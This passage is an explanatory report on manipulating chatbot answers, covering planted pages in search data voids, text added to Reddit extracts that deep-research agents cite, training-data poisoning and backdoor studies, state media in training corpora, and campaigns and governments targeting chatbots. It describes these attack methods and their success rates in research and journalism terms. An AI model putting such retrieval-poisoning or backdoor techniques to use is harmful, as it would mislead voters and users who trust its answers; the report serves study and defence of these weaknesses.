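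The chatbots cited, used or listed the planted page in 156 answers, or 31%.

| Visibility | Pages | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Low-visibility pages appeared in none of the 135 answers that tested them. Excluding them raises the overall rate from 31% to 42.3%. The researchers made this group smaller because they expected it to fail, and a larger one would have lowered the 31% rate. Neither figure is therefore an estimate of how often planted pages succeed in general.

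The three systems had similar overall rates, between 30% and 33%, and Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between them. But Gemini showed pages from the established site more than five times as often as pages from the new ones, while ChatGPT showed both about equally. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that visibility mattered equally for all three systems, so the model could not detect this difference. Gemini may have shown the established site more often because it searches with Google, whose ranking may favour such sites.

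Of the 149 answers that cited or used the planted page's content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, for instance that no other source confirmed the claim. The other 109 repeated the content without a warning. That is 22% of all 504 answers, or 30% of those about high- and medium-visibility pages.

The kind of void also mattered. The researchers compared the odds of success, which are the probability that the page appears divided by the probability that it doesn't:

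odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Breaking-news pages had 3.57 times the average odds of appearing in an answer, and pages for problematic queries had 0.29 times. If an average page had a 30% chance of appearing, these would correspond to chances of about 60% and 11%. One problematic-query page, about 5G towers, appeared in none of nine answers although it was on the established site. The researchers suggest that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but they did not test this. The breaking-news result may not apply to a shooting or an air strike, because the researchers chose harmless events, such as trade fairs, that few other reporters were likely to cover.

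Political claims did about as well as the others, with an odds ratio of 1.08 and a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.6. In one of them, the researchers redefined the old phrase "smoke-filled room" as policymaking done entirely in emoji, and the chatbots cited that page in eight of nine answers. A claim that audits of election technology allow hidden vote manipulation failed all nine times, but it was on a low-visibility page, so its failure doesn't show that the chatbots handle election fraud claims more carefully. The researchers also avoided living people and any group or current event that a false claim could harm, so the political pages didn't test most of what a real campaign would lie about.

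The results are also less precise than 504 answers might suggest, because the answers cover only 56 subjects, and some subjects were much easier to exploit than others for reasons the study could not identify. All the answers come from a single day, and the outcome for roughly one subject in six had changed since the day before.

### Sceptical questions

Wording questions sceptically did little to keep planted pages out of the answers. The pages appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones. These differences could be due to chance, but Guerra and colleagues could rule out that a sceptical tone halved the odds of a planted page appearing.

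Sceptical wording had a clearer effect on warnings. When an answer cited or used the planted content, it carried a warning 41% of the time for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones. Together, the two effects reduced the share of answers that passed on the content without a warning from 25% (42 of 168) to 15% (26 of 168). The researchers call this help weak, and it is unreliable, since Gemini gave a warning in only five of 17 such answers to sceptical questions. But asking a sceptical question takes the user no extra effort.

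A user who has picked up more of the story's vocabulary is somewhat more likely to see the planted page in an answer. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to each neutral question, it appeared in 39% of answers instead of 31%.

### Earlier research on optimised pages

Researchers had studied generative engine optimisation for several years before these tests. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and tested the effect of adding references to a page. In 2024, Pfrommer and colleagues showed that text on a page could get a conversational search system to promote a chosen source, and Wan and colleagues studied which features of a text sway a model when its sources conflict.

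Most of this work started with a fixed set of search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) object in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that this skips the harder problem of getting a page into the results.

The results from the planted pages support that objection. In a separate analysis of ChatGPT's search logs, Guerra and colleagues found that pages with accurate technical terms or prominent statistics had about twice the odds of being retrieved. But after accounting for visibility and other factors, they found that the 46 planted pages with optimised features appeared no more often than the ten without them. They could rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller effect. Optimisation may matter less in a data void because a page there has few competitors, and it would probably matter more on a subject where dozens of pages compete.

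### Thirteen words on a page that agents already use

Zhang and colleagues tested a different approach, in which the false text is on a page that search engines already return. They put 176 questions to three open-source deep-research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink), which split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. The questions formed 11 groups of similarly worded queries on subjects such as antivirus software, restaurants, dating apps, cryptocurrencies and dietary supplements. None of the groups was about politics.

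User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved, and most of it came from Reddit. The same few pages also kept coming back when the wording of a question changed. The researchers measured this as

recurrence of a page = questions for which an agent retrieved it ÷ all questions in the group

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. Anyone able to add text to a page like that could reach people who phrased the question differently.

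The researchers ran software between the agents and Google's search results, and did not post anything on Reddit or any other live site. The software added about 13 words to the short extract that the agent received, but only when a real search returned the page the researchers had chosen. In one test, they added a recommendation for a non-existent restaurant, Sol Azteca, to an extract from a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report listed it alongside real restaurants and described it as "highly recommended".

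| Result with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report named the invented product, if search returned the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Report named the invented product, all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report cited the page, all runs | 61% | 55% | 34% |

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues give 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Their detailed results show that this range is the share of reports that named the invented product, and only among runs in which the search returned the altered page. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* described the range correctly. The rate across all runs is the product of two probabilities:

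P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, given that the page was returned)

One altered page got an invented product into 22% to 37% of all reports, depending on which of the three agents wrote them. For Co-STORM, the figure was 31% (0.606 × 0.506). Agents cited the altered page more often than they mentioned the product, because they could cite a Reddit thread for its genuine advice and leave out the planted sentence.

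Altering three pages instead of one raised the range to between 33% and 46%. The researchers also tested the agents on full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. The added words made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented product appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

Results varied widely by subject. When a search returned the altered page, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside assistance company, depending on the agent, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. Questions about supplements for muscle growth or weight loss rarely brought up a page the researchers had chosen to alter, because few user-written pages came up repeatedly. After Reddit moderators reported real attempts to plant supplement advertising, the researchers ran 460 more varied questions based on Reddit posts, and an invented compound appeared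 in 10% of those reports.

### How far the result applies to commercial products

The experiment doesn't fully support 404 Media's headline, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. All three agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller model that scored lowest in Suzgun and colleagues' test on same-day news. Zhang and colleagues did not attack OpenAI's or Google's own research agents, because they could not intercept those companies' searches and considered it unethical to post false text on the live web.

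They could, however, count the commercial agents' citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the links cited by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those cited by OpenAI's agent. If OpenAI's agent cites a representative sample of what it reads, a planted comment would have far fewer chances to influence it.

The simulation also left out human moderation. A real comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it, and the researchers did not measure how many would. Reddit told 404 Media that it had been detecting manipulated content and fake accounts for 20 years. Tingwei Zhang said of moderation in general that a planted restaurant tip looks just like a real one. Reddit may catch an account that posts the same tip in 50 places but still miss a single planted comment.

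The researchers always put the planted text at the end of the page or extract, where some agents may cut it off. This placement made the text less likely to succeed.

### Well-known politicians, local candidates and slogans

Neither experiment planted a false claim about a real politician, so applying the results to elections takes some guesswork. The best guide to whether a planted page would work is how much other material the question brings up. A page that misstates a sitting senator's position on abortion has to compete with years of news reports, votes and speeches. Alyukov and colleagues' results for the Pravda network fit this, though Claude's use of the network for Ukrainian casualty figures shows that competing material doesn't fully protect chatbots from such pages.

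A famous person can still be the subject of a data void if the claim is new. Guerra and colleagues tested one such case by linking the Jeffrey Epstein scandal to an invented story about an acrylic-nail company. The story appeared in one of nine answers. An invented claim tied to a renewable energy conference did no better on an equally visible page, so heavy coverage of the scandal may not explain why the story appeared so rarely.

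Local candidates have much less protection. In the Millbrook example, the search for Helen Varga found only four pages, so a fifth page about a supposed payment from the data centre's operator would have little competition. But the low-visibility result suggests that a brand-new site may not reach the chatbot, at least in its first month. An established local website, or a partisan lookalike that has been publishing for a year, would have a much better chance.

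The number of voters who read a planted claim also depends on how many ask about it:

voters who read the claim = voters who ask × share of answers that repeat it

If 500 people in Millbrook asked chatbots about the supposed payment, about 150 would see the claim repeated without a warning, based on the 30% rate for visible pages. That could matter in a close state senate race. The estimate assumes that these voters had already heard the rumour, since every question in the experiment mentioned the planted subject. The researchers did not test whether a planted page would appear in answers to a general question such as "Who is Helen Varga?"

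A new slogan resembles the new terms in the experiment, which had close to average success. One of these terms was the "Mandate Skew Index", an invented measure of the gap between a party's share of the vote and its power in government. The chatbots cited its page on the established site in seven of nine answers. A campaign that popularises its own phrase would also teach voters what to type. But if the slogan catches on, reporters and opponents will write about it too, so the campaign may be the only source on it for just the first few days.

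All of these estimates are for a single page. Guerra and colleagues expect several pages repeating the same claim to be more effective, partly because they would seem to confirm each other, but did not test this.

Coverage offers less protection against text added to an existing page, because that page already appears in search results. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of political questions by Mochizuki and colleagues, in which outsiders could easily modify 7% to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The risk probably varies by question. Answers about voting rules link mostly to government sites, which the public can't edit. In States United's test, ChatGPT's answers about candidates relied more on Wikipedia, but many more people monitor a governor's Wikipedia article than an old Reddit thread.

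Researchers could use the interception method to test this directly in politics without misleading any voters. They could add an invented endorsement to the extract from a real thread about a Senate race, changing only the copy that reaches the agent, and count how many reports mention it. They could then repeat the test for a city council race and compare the results.

### Whether slanted answers change people's views

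A false claim in an answer affects an election only if it influences the person reading it. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, posted on 18 August 2026, reports an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. If nobody wins a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer those votes to each voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority.

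The researchers pre-registered the study, meaning they recorded their plan in advance. They randomly assigned participants to AI-supported search that returned material either for or against ranked-choice voting, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the material strongly affected participants' attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Participants who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both.

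All four groups got slanted material, so the study compares people pushed in opposite directions. The gap between them is probably larger than the effect of reading one slanted answer instead of a balanced one.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured something closer to that change. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations:

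*d* = (average with summary − average without) ÷ standard deviation

Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more favorable by 0.25 standard deviations, and those that stressed harms made them less favorable by 0.27. A shift of 0.25 would move a typical person from the middle of the group without a summary to about its 60th percentile. Support for related public policies, which is closer to a political opinion, fell by 0.23 standard deviations after a summary that stressed harms but hardly changed after one that stressed benefits.

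The two studies had conflicting results about trust. In the ranked-choice experiment, slanted material had less influence on people who already trusted AI and more on people who believed that machines are naturally objective. Xu and colleagues found that several of the effects were stronger among people with more trust in AI. The studies used different topics and formats, and "trust in AI" can mean confidence in a product or a belief that computers have no opinions, so these results don't show which voters are most at risk.

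The two studies' findings on familiarity are more alike, although Xu and colleagues found that it reduced the influence only of summaries that stressed benefits. Neither study measured votes, and a claim about a candidate may change fewer minds than one about a little-known policy, because many voters already support a party. Party loyalty protects voters less in a primary or a non-partisan council race, where they may know nothing about the candidates and a chatbot may find only a few pages about them.

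## Evidence on text in the training data

Text that a model learned in training can affect any answer, while a planted page can affect one only if a search finds it. Training text matters most when a chatbot doesn't search. In Japan, several models still steered left-leaning voters to the Communist Party when researchers switched search off.

There is fairly good evidence that large bodies of text, such as a country's censored press, influence what models say. There is much less evidence that a campaign could do the same by posting text for that purpose.

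### From web page to training text

Companies disclose little about what they train on, so researchers mostly study open collections. Many of these start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that releases about two billion pages a month. Its crawler saves a page's raw code without running the scripts that some sites use to load their text. DFRLab found that it had therefore saved pages without their text from several sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content under other names. The Pravda network, which some researchers believe is aimed at training data, gives crawlers a directory of its pages. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

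Developers then extract the main text from each page and filter out pages that are in the wrong language, badly written or full of repetition. To see how much planted text would get through, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, swapped real comments for their own in saved copies of web pages and ran the copies through an open set of filters. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

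P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

The filters rejected most pages, with or without planted text. Pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time. Someone who posted on random pages would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the collection. Targeting only pages with comment sections would cut that to about 6,300, if the crawler returned to those pages and moderators left the comments up.

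Developers also remove duplicates, but this did not keep out the planted comments, probably because each one was on a different page. Copies of whole articles often survive too. FineWeb, a large open collection, removes copies within each crawl but not between crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would reduce that to 58 million.

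Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text. In 2023, Common Crawl archived at least 17 copies of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence, the model reproduced the article almost word for word. It did not do the same for a site from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. A model can also complete an article it has memorised and still answer, when asked, that the article's claims are false.

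Some developers also filter by subject. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that its developers filtered Russian-language text on subjects such as LGBT rights, where Russian law suppresses opposing views, because they expected what was still published to give only the state's side.

Training on all this text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but isn't yet a chatbot. Developers then tune it on sample conversations and on answers that people preferred. Tuning uses far less text, but it comes last and can weaken what the model learned earlier.

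### How much state media the collections contain

State media make up 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in FineWeb's English crawls. Their share is much higher in some languages with little online text, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). These figures include editorially independent public broadcasters, which is why the share is 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards.

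Li and colleagues also report that government-controlled outlets' share of English-language pages from state media rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers. As a share of all English-language pages, controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The controlled group includes Voice of America, whose parent agency the researchers' source reclassified in 2025.

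State outlets' own sites supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual edition, but that count misses text that other sites have copied. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for matching wording instead. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, they searched CulturaX, another open collection, for five-word sequences that matched 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party.

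About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, around 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 24% matched. The two studies used different collections, but reposting probably explains much of the gap between 0.2% and 1.64%. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and ordinary web pages "until it looks like part of the broader information environment". A developer who blocked every official Chinese outlet would still collect many of these copies.

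### What extra training on state media did

To test whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, on Chinese documents. They then compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of the same model without the extra documents. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

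When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After the extra training, it answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflected the people's democracy. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly those with similar scripts, such as Japanese.

Part of the 80% figure reflects the effect of training on Chinese text of any kind. The project's companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, shows that ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable. Scripted articles had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then web pages. This ordering is better evidence of the state's influence than the 80% figure, which also measures only how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

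The 6,400 articles also came at the end of training, when new text has more influence. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* says this calls for caution. The same articles would probably have had less effect if they had been scattered through the original training text.

### Answers in different languages

If the Chinese press has influenced commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In a blind test of GPT-3.5, nine people rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Ratings did not differ meaningfully for prompts unrelated to China, so the model wasn't simply more positive in Chinese.

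Waight and colleagues then asked about politics in 37 countries where one language dominates and where at least 70% of that language's speakers live. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in its own language were to those in power, compared with answers in English. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the country comparison with GPT-5.5, a much newer model than GPT-3.5.

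Chatbots' answers also differ by language where the state does not control the press. Older versions of ChatGPT gave more conservative answers in Polish than in Swedish on abortion, economics and health policy, according to a study covered in Notes from Poland's *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish finds academic study* (2025). That could reflect what people in the two countries write, but companies' rules may also differ by market. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region of origin affects its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation policies, and that these influences are hard to separate from outside.

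The extra training shows that state media can produce this kind of difference, and the country comparison is consistent with that. Together they make a good case that press control affects chatbots through their training data, but they can't show how much of the difference it explains. Hendrix highlights the researchers' concern that a chatbot separates a claim from its source, "effectively laundering" text shaped by governments into something that sounds objective. The researchers have no evidence that any government did this on purpose, but a state that controls its newspapers can influence chatbots without targeting them.

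### What 250 poisoned documents did

A campaign without a national press would have to plant its own text. The best-known evidence that this could be easy is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on text that included 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents.

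Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (a fixed string of characters) and then 400 to 900 random tokens (word fragments). The models learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. Such a hidden response is called a backdoor. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size tested, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

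Before this study, researchers generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models harder to attack. In the study, the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the text. Smaller experiments gave the same result for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and for a trigger added during tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests.

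DFRLab overstates the result when it writes that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. The biggest model in the main experiment had about a thirtieth as many parameters as the one DFRLab tested.

Changing a model's political opinion would also be much harder than planting a backdoor. The trigger was an arbitrary string, so little or no other training text taught the model a different response to it. A well-known senator appears in a vast number of documents that would compete with 250 planted ones. The backdoor works only if voters type the trigger, whereas a propagandist wants to influence answers to ordinary questions. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot.

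The result may apply better to someone almost nobody has written about, such as Helen Varga, the invented candidate in Millbrook. Her name would be nearly as rare in the training data as the trigger was, and there would be few other documents about her to outweigh a few hundred planted ones. But no one has tested whether a model would learn a false claim that way and still repeat it after tuning.

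Experiments on false facts suggest that new training text could change a model's political answers abruptly. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that a model given further training on false statements began to answer that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. When all the new text was false, the model's answers shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens. However, a campaign could not ensure that a model was trained only on the campaign's text, and a political question has no single correct answer to replace.

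### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues came closer to testing opinions. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, compared with a model trained without planted text.

| Model size (parameters) | Planted share of training text | Base model | After tuning |
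|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |

In the base models, the amount of planted text again seems to have mattered more than its share of the training text. The smaller model shifted by 9.5 points after about 260,000 planted tokens. The larger one shifted by 11.2 points after about 520,000, although its share of planted text was only a tenth of the smaller model's.

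Tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The planted text in the table was labeled as a chat between a user and an assistant, so a filter could easily catch it. When the researchers removed those labels to make the text look more like real comments, the largest model showed no effect after tuning, even at the highest share of planted text.

The effect could be even smaller in commercial models, which are far larger and go through much more tuning. But the results don't rule out a small lasting effect for a candidate whom the developer's tuning never mentions, because the tuning in this experiment didn't mention the companies either.

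### Danish candidate surveys

A model can acquire a political lean without anyone planting text in its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify about 1.4 million English documents from the training sets of three open models. There were 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the main training text, and 4.5 to 6.3 times as many in one model's tuning data.

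Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training text closely matched those of the models, with a correlation of 0.88. Most of the base models showed this match before any tuning. A correlation over eight issues doesn't prove that the text caused the models' positions. Proving that would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text.

In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families to respond to statements from surveys that Danish candidates had answered in 2022 and 2026. They gave the models no background information, so the answers had to come from training. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that every model was at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats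 and The Alternative, a green party.

The researchers also created fictitious voters from real candidates' survey answers and asked the models which party each should vote for. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right disproportionately often, so their advice did not simply follow their own positions. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. As in Japan, some parties may have benefited from being the best-known representatives of a position.

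The test rules out live search as the cause but can't separate the effect of web text from that of tuning. In a University of Copenhagen article (2024) about an earlier study of Llama, Brandl said that people who reward a model for avoiding racist or sexist answers may also push it towards positions more common on the left. A lean to the left also doesn't suggest that anyone manipulated the training text, since either ordinary writing or company policy could produce one.

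### Training compared with retrieval

Influencing answers through training data is much slower than through retrieval. The BBC journalist's hot dog ranking reached Google and ChatGPT within 24 hours, while the newest training cutoff among the chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' February 2026 test was more than a year old. Training data is therefore better suited to influencing answers about parties, governments and long-running disputes than about a candidate who has only recently entered a race.

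Planting text in training data also takes more work than exploiting a data void, and the result is less certain. A single web page was enough in many of the data void experiments. To match the lowest planted share that Graf and colleagues used for their largest model, a campaign would need about 10,000 short comments in the training text. At their survival rates, it would have to post roughly 260,000 comments on suitable pages, for a shift of about two points after tuning.

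State media can also influence answers through retrieval. When Li and colleagues gave four older models a country's state media articles along with questions about disputed territories, the answers moved towards that country's claims without any extra training.

Text in a model's training data affects its answers for longer, because the model keeps what it learned until the company retrains or replaces it. DFRLab says full retraining is the only remedy, but Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. A replacement model can still learn from the same text if its developer trains it on the same archive.

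Outsiders will also find influence through training data harder to detect, because there is no link or search log to check. For closed models, they can only look for traces, such as distinctive phrases that the model completes from memory. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models completed 3% to 10% of the Chinese state media phrases they tried, which suggests that the models had been trained on the text but doesn't show that it changed any particular answer. Developers can search their own data before training, but a planted comment can be as hard to recognise there as on Reddit.

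## Campaigns that write for chatbots

Campaigns that want to influence chatbots have mostly published web pages for searches to find. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat, did this during a primary for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had given only basic information about him and left out his focus on helping small businesses. After he added a page of questions and answers to his campaign website, chatbots connected his personal history with his policy goals, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

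One chatbot also changed its advice on whom to support in the primary. It first recommended Lloyd's opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses, but it favoured Lloyd after he updated his site. The Q&A probably contributed, since a search for a little-known candidate returns few other pages. But two answers are weak evidence, because a chatbot that picked each candidate half the time would name Lakins first and Lloyd second in a quarter of such pairs, even if nothing on the web had changed.

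Lloyd was following a report from CampSight, a tool that the progressive group Run for Something Action Fund launched in June 2026. The group began the project to find out what answers ChatGPT was giving about its 400 or so endorsed candidates, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). CampSight rated Lloyd's website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia as weak, and recommended posting threads on Reddit so that chatbots would start using them. However, the changes credited with helping Lloyd were to his own website.

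Candidates have good reason to check chatbots' answers. Before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026, Demos found errors in more than a third of AI answers about the vote, including invented candidates and financial scandals. *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, written by consultants in Campaigns and Elections, reports that AI answers in one state cited an opponent's campaign ad as a factual source on a candidate's economic policy.

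In a test by Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates, new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. The company also found that three chatbots repeated the slogan of Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Alaska: "Fish. Family. Freedom." Meg Schwenzfeier, one of its founders, told The New York Times that the company was still exploring why. A Senate candidate's slogan normally appears on her website, in her advertisements and in news reports, so the chatbots could have picked it up from any of these.

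### What party operatives knew

Six months before the midterms, most operatives in both parties did not know what chatbots would tell voters about their candidates or how to change an unfavourable answer. The Washington news site NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists, and many operatives admitted privately that they had spent little time on the subject. Campaigns were already busy getting their message out and contacting voters, and some strategists said campaigns still did too little about ordinary search engines.

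American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates, was an exception. In 2025 it began a serious effort to publish its opposition research in forms that AI systems could search easily. Its president, Pat Dennis, said that "nobody has written that playbook yet". NOTUS does not report any measurement of whether the effort changed chatbots' answers. Some operatives suspected that other organisations were quietly doing similar work.

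The usual advice is to write plainly about a candidate's background and policies and to publish on many platforms. Operatives also consider Wikipedia important but say it is harder for campaigns to edit. The consultancy GPS Impact, which helps campaigns with this work, logged tens of thousands of searches and concluded that campaigns can influence AI answers (*Five Ways Campaigns Can Win AI Search*, in Campaigns and Elections). Search logs can't establish that without a comparison.

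### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

At least one government contract names chatbot answers as a target. In September 2025, Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's 2020 campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered a $6 million contract to work for Israel through the advertising group Havas. It registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the US for foreign governments to register and file their contracts. The firm's tasks included "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to the agreement as quoted by Responsible Statecraft. The wording is clumsy, but the obvious reading is that Israel wanted to influence how ChatGPT and similar systems described certain subjects.

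Most of the work in that contract was ordinary digital advertising. *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists at least 100 videos, graphics and other pieces a month, with 5,000 variants, and 50 million paid views a month. The firm had to tailor 80% of the content to young people's platforms. A later filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October 2026, all for "Digital Advertising". It describes a national campaign against antisemitism and does not mention chatbots.

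Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the total at $46.5 million, which equals the original $6 million plus a $9 million figure from December 2025 and $31.5 million in later payments. But Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* describes the December change as an increase from $6 million to $9 million. If that is right, the total would be $40.5 million. Neither figure shows how much of the money Israel spent on chatbots, and it could be a small part.

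Parscale confirmed to a reporter that he was using websites to influence search results and chatbots. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counted at least 11, with names such as PaxPoint, Fact Signal and Truth About Iran. Most attract only a few hundred visitors a month, which suggests their owners don't expect many people to read them directly. Market Brew, which Parscale's firm invests in, built an imitation AI platform to see which pages it would select. The company's founder, Scott Stouffer, said nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but a publisher can make its pages more likely to be retrieved.

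Reporters who tested the chatbots got different results. In April 2026, ChatGPT cited none of the sites when a reporter searched with wording taken from one of them, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. In July, Drop Site found that Perplexity cited Allyvia, one of the sites, in an answer about US military cooperation with Israel, and that Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity cited sites from the network in answers about technological cooperation. The tests used different questions and partly different chatbots, so they don't show that the sites became more visible between April and July.

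Drop Site wrote that the campaign was working. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* went further, reporting that AI models, particularly those behind Gemini and Copilot, had been "successfully trained" on the sites. The evidence supports only a weaker claim. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) is strongly hostile to Israel but describes Drop Site's findings more carefully.

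Drop Site found 912 captures of the sites in Common Crawl from January to June 2026. It also asked chatbots questions that did not seem to trigger a search, and found signs of the sites' material in answers from Gemini and Copilot, but no such pattern in answers from ChatGPT or Claude. A capture doesn't show that a developer trained a model on the page. A chatbot may also search without showing it, or repeat the same claim from another source. These tests show that chatbots retrieved the sites for some questions, but not that the sites changed the chatbots' training or the substance of their answers.

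### The Hanover Institute

Israel's other known project of this kind is harder to classify, because the contracts do not mention chatbots. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing in bulk on 6 August 2026 and had released more than 100 reports within two weeks. Piro, a New York media company, distributes them for Israel's government advertising agency. The reports' titles are questions someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?"

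Other signs suggest that Piro had chatbots in mind. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that the site includes llms.txt, a file meant to help language models read its pages. Piro also sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, described the work for Israel as publishing accurate, sourced facts and countering misinformation. The evidence that Piro intended to influence chatbots is strong but circumstantial.

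The Jerusalem Post found two work orders in Piro's filings. One was for a $900,000 digital storytelling project, including $400,000 for video production. The other was for $100,000 of "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and other subjects. The filings don't show how much of either sum went to Hanover or whether Israel paid the full amounts.

Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited Hanover when Politico tested them with neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. When The Jerusalem Post asked "Is the IDF the most moral army?", Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources. That question nearly repeats the title of a Hanover page, so, as with NewsGuard's audit of local-news lookalikes, the test can't show how often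 users would encounter the page.

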